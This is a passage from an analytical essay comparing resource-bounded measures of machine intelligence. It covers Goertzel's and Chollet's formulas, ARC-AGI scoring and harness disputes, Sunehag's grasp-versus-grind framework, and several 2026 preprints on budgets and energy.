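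The problem arises whenever the first unit of computation helps more than later ones, even if the numbers are not extreme. With the accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed for their mail sorter, a 1-second network provides 59 percentage points of accuracy per second, a 2-second network 42, and a 5-second network 20. An even faster, less accurate network would have a higher ratio than any of these. Measuring achievement in bits, as Yudkowsky does, does not solve the problem. A system that reaches the best billionth of outcomes gets about 30 bits, but if it uses 1,000 units of computation, its ratio is still lower than that of a device that gets 1 bit from 1 unit.

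Another flaw in Goertzel's formula is that an agent can raise its score by giving up, because V is the average reward over all runs and does not vary with Q. Consider an agent that always earns 1 by using 100 units, for a score of 0.01. If it gives up half the time after 1 unit, earning nothing, its average reward falls to 0.5, but its score rises to 0.5 × 0.5/1 + 0.5 × 0.5/100, or about 0.25. This is about 25 times its original score. If the formula instead divided each run's reward by the resources used in that run, the score would fall to 0.005.

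Ratios work when two systems achieve the same result, since the one that uses fewer resources is clearly more efficient. Subtracting a penalty for resource use removes the advantage that ratios give trivial devices, but only if the penalty is low enough. At 0.0001 per unit, the capable system in the table scores 0.8 and the device about 0.01. At 0.001 per unit, the capable system scores −0.1, while the device's score is still slightly positive. Goertzel mentions another possibility, treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside achievement. One system would then outrank another only if it was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so neither the device nor the capable system would outrank the other.

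### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Setting a minimum level of achievement also removes trivial devices. François Chollet, an AI researcher, uses such a threshold in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the tester places on solving it.
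- C is a curriculum, meaning the series of situations and feedback on which the system trains, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that often fails gets less credit.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest solution that one could not derive from the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.
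- P, for priors, is the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system receives in training and did not already have, measured against the length of the same solution.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest program that fits both may be "true if x is above 0", but it mislabels a later point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one would label it correctly.

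Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and GD is 0.4. A system that starts with 200 relevant bits and absorbs another 300 in training has a ratio of 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. If it needed 600 bits from training instead, its ratio would be 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. Chollet counts experience only while it still teaches the system something. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in its first ten lessons, the next ninety don't count, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

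Block's lookup table, which Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent, scores zero on this measure. It contains the whole solution from the start, so P is 1 and GD is 0. Chollet penalizes a system for the information its designer puts into it. He also separates the learner from the program it produces, and attributes intelligence only to the learner. He therefore regards a network that has finished training on a game as a product of intelligence, even if it plays with great skill.

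The formula ignores computing time. P, E and GD depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of programs, not their running time. A system that turns its training data into a solution in a second gets the same score as one that takes a century with the same data. Chollet left computation out deliberately. He listed efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as things researchers could add to the formula, for example as penalties, but he considered efficiency with information the most useful guide for AI research at the time.

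The threshold θ prevents a device from scoring well by doing almost nothing. A second version of the formula replaces θ with the highest skill each system can reach, so a poor learner could score well by quickly reaching its low limit. Its low skill and the low difficulty of the target would lower its score, but might not cancel the advantage of a very small P + E. Chollet says that comparing the efficiency of systems with very different skills is not meaningful, and recommends a fixed threshold that all of them can reach.

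Because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, he proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must produce the grid that completes another pair. The puzzles rely on knowledge people are thought to have from birth, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle is different, which is meant to hold P and E roughly equal for everyone. But the score is just the share of puzzles solved and uses none of the formula's terms.

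### Buying a higher score with computation

Chollet and Mike Knoop later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on these puzzles. In an early contest in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The preview solved 75.7% of a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at one level of computation and 87.5% with about 172 times as much, which roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles. The ratio of score to computation would be about 149 times higher for the run that used less computation, although both runs used the same model.

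ARC Prize now reports a system's score and its cost per task as two numbers instead of a ratio. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots one against the other and connects the results of the same model at different levels of reasoning. ARC Prize's competitions cap computation. Entries for ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark, run offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Such a cap encourages cheap methods. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at $0.20 per puzzle.

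Prices do not reflect what a model learned beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new benchmark, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. In Chollet's terms, the model had priors that the score did not take into account.

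### Counting actions instead of computation

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with short games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* recognises that a player can save data, time, computation or risk, but measures efficiency by a single quantity, the number of actions. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the AI system takes, its score for completing the level is:

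score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system gets 100% for using 10, 25% for using 20 and 4% for using 50. The foundation stops the run at 50 because long runs are expensive and would add little to the score. The limit of 115% prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring software, gives a formula that squares the ratio before applying this limit. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit first, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text agrees with *VISTA*.

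Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. If a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

The result also depends on which people set the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, it compared systems with the second-best of ten players. By April it had switched to the median of the players who completed each level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player 14, a system that takes 20 scores 25% under the first rule and 49% under the second.

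Counting actions penalises trial and error in the game, but not in the system's reasoning. The game waits between moves, and *ARC-AGI-3* states that reasoning steps and calls to software tools do not count as actions. A system that had worked out the rules could therefore search through a million possible sequences of moves before its next move without lowering its score. In this respect the benchmark follows Chollet's formula, which accounts for experience but not computation.

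### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same new OpenAI model on the 55 semi-private games. The harness, the software that connected the model to the games, differed between the two. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

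The two results also came from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second, so it is fairer to compare them row by row. The costs here are the foundation's totals divided by 55.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
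| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With either harness, the run with maximum reasoning was also the cheapest, presumably because better moves finish a game in fewer steps.

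With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's own measure, it is more efficient than the typical person tested, but it is much less efficient by price. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Most of that money paid for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. These prices don't measure computation directly, but they show how much a ranking by actions can differ from a ranking by cost.

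The right score for Astra depends on what counts as part of the agent. The foundation still reports the Standard result to treat every company's models alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history had greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People keep their train of thought between moves, so it is reasonable to let a model do the same.

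Chollet responded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, by allowing general settings that are available to all of a company's customers, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This fits his definition, which counts prior knowledge of a task against a system but does not count memory against it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of what the rule is meant to exclude. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, and 0% without the harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

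## Sunehag's comparison of systems across work budgets

A single score does not show how well a system would have done with more computation or less. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a preprint from October 2026, Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind compares systems by what they can achieve at every level of computation, which he calls their grasp of a task. He contrasts grasp with grind, which is success that takes a great deal of work. A chess novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once, even if both then choose the same move. The paper develops the idea through definitions, proofs and small worked examples, and does not measure the grasp of any existing AI system.

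### Work, hints and levels of performance

A comparison starts by fixing the task, the way of scoring answers and the operations that count as work. The system begins in some state, which includes its program and everything it has stored. It may also receive an extra input, such as a hint. The longest input allowed is the input bound, λ. Sunehag then defines three quantities:

- **Least work** is the smallest amount of work with which the system can reach a given level of performance, if it receives the best input of at most λ symbols.
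- **Grasp** is the set of performance levels the system can reach with at most w units of work and an input of at most λ symbols.
- **Work-bounded complexity** is the length of the shortest input with which the system can reach a given level within w units of work.

In Sunehag's main example, a checking program accepts exactly one string of n binary digits, and the system has to find it. The system treats any hint as the first digits of the answer and tests every string that begins with them, in numerical order. The accepted string is all ones, so the system tests it last. Each test counts as one unit of work, and no other step is counted.

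Suppose n is 20. Without a hint, the system needs 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. Each digit of the hint halves that number, so a 10-digit hint leaves 1,024. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the system needs an 11-digit hint, so the work-bounded complexity is 11 digits.

These figures apply to one procedure on one task. If the accepted string had been twenty zeros, the system would have found it on the first test without any hint. A cleverer system might work out the accepted string by studying the checking program.

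For a comparison to be fair, both systems must also get the same amount of help. Suppose a second system runs the same search but has the first ten digits of the answer stored, and treats any hint as the digits after those ten.

| Input bound | Tests needed, nothing stored | Tests needed, ten digits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 digits | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 5 digits | 32,768 | 32 |
| 10 digits | 1,024 | 1 |
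| 20 digits | 1 | 1 |

If an evaluator gave a 10-digit hint to the first system and none to the second, both would need 1,024 tests and would appear equal. They are actually equal when the bound is 20 digits, because the input can then contain the whole answer and the stored digits no longer help. At smaller bounds, the stored digits are what Sunehag calls work-reducing information. He describes one kind of learning as earlier computation leaving something in the system's state that lowers the least work needed for a later task, with the input bound unchanged.

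To make the bound comparable across tasks, Sunehag sets it to the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest acceptable answer, given the task, plus a small margin. He calls the least work at this bound the depth of the task, adapting an idea of the physicist Charles Bennett. The search task has a short description however large n is, because "try every string until the checker accepts one" is a complete procedure. With this procedure, the work at that bound grows exponentially with n. A long random string, by contrast, has a long description but takes little work to produce, because a program that stores the string only has to copy it out.

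Like Legg and Hutter's measure, depth depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines may change the length of the shortest program by only ten digits, but in the search example ten more digits of input can reduce the work by a factor of 1,024.

### Systems that cannot be ranked

One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can match every level of performance the second can reach, with no more work. Suppose two systems need the following amounts of work to reach three scores on the same test, with the same input bound.

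| Score | Work needed by A | Work needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 2,000 |

With a budget of 50 units, only A reaches 60%. With 2,000 units, B reaches 90% and A only 80%. Neither system dominates the other, so Sunehag's comparison leaves them unranked. This makes the comparison a partial order, which is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Someone who knows the budget can still choose between the two, because B is at least as good as A at every budget of 100 units or more.

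The main fault of dividing achievement by resources is that it can rank a trivial device above a capable system. Sunehag's partial order avoids this because it puts the device ahead only at budgets too small for the capable system to achieve anything. However, it often can't determine which of two systems is more intelligent. Sunehag suggests that dominance across a broad family of tasks gives a view of intelligence based on efficiency, but a system that is far better on 999 tasks and slightly slower on one would not dominate, because dominance must hold on every task in the family. Legg and Hutter's weighted sum would rank any two systems, but the choice of weights would need to be justified.

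### What belongs to the system

The results also depend on the system boundary, meaning what is counted as part of the system. A language model often runs inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, tests the model's answers and determines whether to try again. The controller's operations count as work only if the boundary includes the controller. If it doesn't, the controller's prompts count as input rather than as a product of the system's computation.

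Sunehag says that a system knows how to solve a task if it can do so within a given work budget and input bound. A model with a good controller may therefore know how to solve a problem that the same model alone does not. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 was partly about whether to count the controller as part of the system.

A boundary can also enclose a group. In one of Sunehag's examples, two components each receive a binary digit and have to report whether the digits differ. A single process that sees both digits needs 5 operations. Two components with fixed roles, one sending its digit and the other reporting the result, need 13. Without fixed roles they need 18, because each component sends its digit and reports the result.

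Language models show a similar pattern. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated from OpenAI's published results on a security benchmark that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as one agent to reach the same score. Sixteen agents needed about twice as many again, by Ord's estimate. Sunehag's work budget counts total computation, but a group may still finish sooner because its members work in parallel. A group with a worse grasp can therefore be the better choice when an answer is urgent.

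### Answers that vary from one attempt to the next

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Least work can hide this difference if the permitted input can determine the model's word choices, because one attempt is then enough to produce any answer the model could give, however unlikely that answer would otherwise be.

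Sunehag therefore defines a reliable work budget, the smallest budget at which some permitted input succeeds with at least a required probability. Suppose two models use the same amount of work per attempt, but one is right 10% of the time and the other 40%. A checker recognises correct answers, so each model can keep trying until it succeeds. To succeed with 90% probability, the first model needs a budget of 22 attempts and the second needs 5. For 99%, they need 44 and 10. If an input could dictate the answer, both would have a least work of one attempt.

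The checker has to be accurate. In another example, a model writes drafts of a function that returns the larger of two binary values, and half of the drafts are correct. A controller requests two drafts and returns the first that passes its tests. If it tests all four pairs of values, it returns a correct function 75% of the time. If it tests only the pairs in which both values are equal, the faulty drafts also pass, so it always returns the first draft, which is correct only 50% of the time.

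Adding the budgets that finish each stage of a job with a given reliability also does not give a budget that finishes the whole job with that reliability. Suppose a job has two independent stages, each of which takes 1 unit of work 90% of the time and 11 units otherwise. A budget of 1 unit is enough to finish either stage with 90% reliability. But both stages finish within 2 units only 81% of the time, so the whole job needs a budget of 12 units for 90% reliability, even though it takes only 4 on average.

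### Who finds the hint

Least work and the reliable work budget both assume that the system receives the best permitted input. Sunehag states that his definition of the reliable budget does not assume an algorithm for finding that input. In the 20-digit search, only someone who already knows half the answer can supply the hint that reduces a million tests to 1,024.

Suppose a controller inside the boundary has to find the hint. It tries all 1,024 possible 10-digit hints in order and runs 1,024 tests with each. The right hint comes last, so the controller runs 1,048,576 tests. The system needs the same number without a hint, so the whole saving came from the person who supplied the hint.

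Sunehag counts this search as work when a controller performs it, and he proves an upper limit on the work it needs. There are 2^(λ+1) − 1 binary inputs of at most λ digits. If each attempt takes at most T units of work and a test can recognise success, a controller can find a working input with about (2^(λ+1) − 1) × T units, plus some setup work. When λ is 10, leaving out the work of choosing the input can therefore understate the total by a factor of at most about 2,000. For a prompt of 100 characters, at eight bits each, this limit rises to about 10²⁴¹.

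An evaluator can avoid the problem by permitting only one fixed input, or none. Least work is then the work the system does. If the evaluator permits more inputs, grasp measures what the system could achieve with an ideal helper. This measure may suit a tool whose users know how to prompt it, but it overstates what the system can do by itself.

A good starting state raises the same question, because someone or something had to produce it. Sunehag describes a row of binary cells in which a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its right-hand neighbour differ, and 0 if they match. Simulating every step takes 524,800 updates to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps. A much shorter method is to scan along the row and compare the cell's starting value with that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A system that already stores this shortcut needs far less work, but its least work does not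 include the work of discovering the shortcut.

Sunehag treats the discovery as a separate task. He defines acquisition depth as the depth of the task of producing a state with a required capability. For example, suppose each of ten workers is suited to exactly one of ten roles. Once a system has stored the right assignment, it can fill any role with one action. But finding the assignment by trying workers in roles can take 45 trials.

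This counts the work of searching for a good program, which bounded optimality leaves out. But acquisition depth is also a minimum over permitted inputs, so the process that produces the state receives the best instructions that fit within the bound. Acquisition depth doesn't count the work of finding those instructions.

### Agents that plan their own computation

Each of Sunehag's agents has a work budget that covers reading observations, updating beliefs, storing results and choosing what to compute next, so metareasoning leaves less of the budget for acting. Hutter's AIXItl, by contrast, is not subject to its own time limit.

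Storing results can greatly reduce later work. Suppose an agent sees one more binary digit each day and has to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. If it keeps its previous answer and its place in the sequence, each report takes 2 steps. If it starts again from the beginning, the report on day n takes n + 1 steps. Over 100 days, the first method takes 200 steps and the second takes 5,150.

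Stored resources also take work to build and maintain. Sunehag compares complete plans over a fixed number of tasks by adding up the length of the agent's starting state and inputs, the work of acquiring resources, the work of carrying out tasks and upkeep, and the storage used. Suppose a tool takes 30 units of work to build and 2 units per task to maintain, and saves 5 units per task. If all work counts equally and storage isn't counted, the tool is worthwhile for an agent that expects more than ten tasks.

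The calculation changes if the tool helps less often over time. A tool that saves 1 unit on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saves only 10 units over the first 1,000 tasks. Any fixed upkeep per task, however small, will eventually add up to more than the tool saves.

One plan may need less work but more storage than another, so plans also form a partial order until someone assigns a weight to each quantity. The weights determine how much each unit of work or storage counts against a plan. The framework also limits how much an agent can store.

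Under every plan, the agent must make its choices inside the boundary, using only what it knows at the time. Deliberation therefore always counts, including deliberation about how long to deliberate. But Sunehag's method compares plans that already exist. It penalizes a plan for the length of its program, but counts the work of inventing the plan only if the agent did that work after the comparison began. The framework can show that one plan uses less work than another, but it gives the agent no general way to find the best plan.

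### Budgets and energy in other recent definitions

Three other preprints from 2026 also tie intelligence to limited resources, and they too rely on theoretical arguments and small examples. Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI*, from January, defines artificial general intelligence using a budget with separate limits on computation, memory, training samples, time and the use of outside tools.

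An agent qualifies if it meets nine requirements. One is breadth, a minimum score on all but a small share of tasks. Another is that an agent able to do two tasks separately can usually do them in combination with only a moderate increase in its budget. The definition relies on thresholds, much like Simon's aspiration levels, so applying it doesn't require finding a maximiser. But someone has to choose the thresholds, and the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that meets them with a thousandth of the budget from one that uses all of it, as Sunehag's comparison across budgets would.

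Majumdar argues that an agent can easily lose its general intelligence when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the breadth requirement lets an agent fail on 5% of tasks. If the agent fails on even one task, raising that task's probability to just over 5% breaks the requirement. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can do this, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. An agent that currently fails on 1% of tasks still meets the requirement after any shift of up to 4% of the total probability.

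Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, measures resources by energy. Crystals and hurricanes build up order without being intelligent, so Djordjevic counts only structure that helps a system predict or control things that matter to its goals or survival. He measures useful structure as the information the system's internal state carries about those things, beyond what its past observations already provide. He defines learning efficiency as the gain in useful structure divided by the energy dissipated. He keeps this separate from adaptive reach, the average probability of success across a range of environments.

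In his example, three agents train for eight rounds. Each round presents two random binary digits, and only the first determines the right action. Djordjevic measures energy in units of Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy | Useful bits per unit of energy | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
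| Memorises all four cases | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant digit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents do equally well in training, but the second stores an irrelevant bit and does worse in new environments. The energy figures are based on the assumption that the larger memory needs three erasures per round and the smaller ones need two. Djordjevic also describes experiments that could test his definition, such as checking whether useful structure predicts adaptation better than the number of parameters does.

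Keeping efficiency and reach separate is sensible, because a trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, however capable it is. A more serious problem is that the measure of useful structure does not count what an agent works out by computation alone. Suppose an agent sees a 500-digit number and earns a reward for saying correctly whether it is prime. The answer follows from what the agent has already observed, so the formula assigns no useful structure to working it out. The energy used in the calculation lowers the agent's efficiency, and only adaptive reach would reflect its success. Like standard probability theory, the formula assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from its observations.

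*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) defines intelligence relative to an agent with finite memory, computation and energy. Li argues that an agent's power supply limits how complex each change in its internal model can be, and that this limit forces the agent to represent the world in discrete symbols. But Landauer's limit would allow a 20-watt machine at room temperature to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. That limit seems too loose to force any particular way of representing the world.
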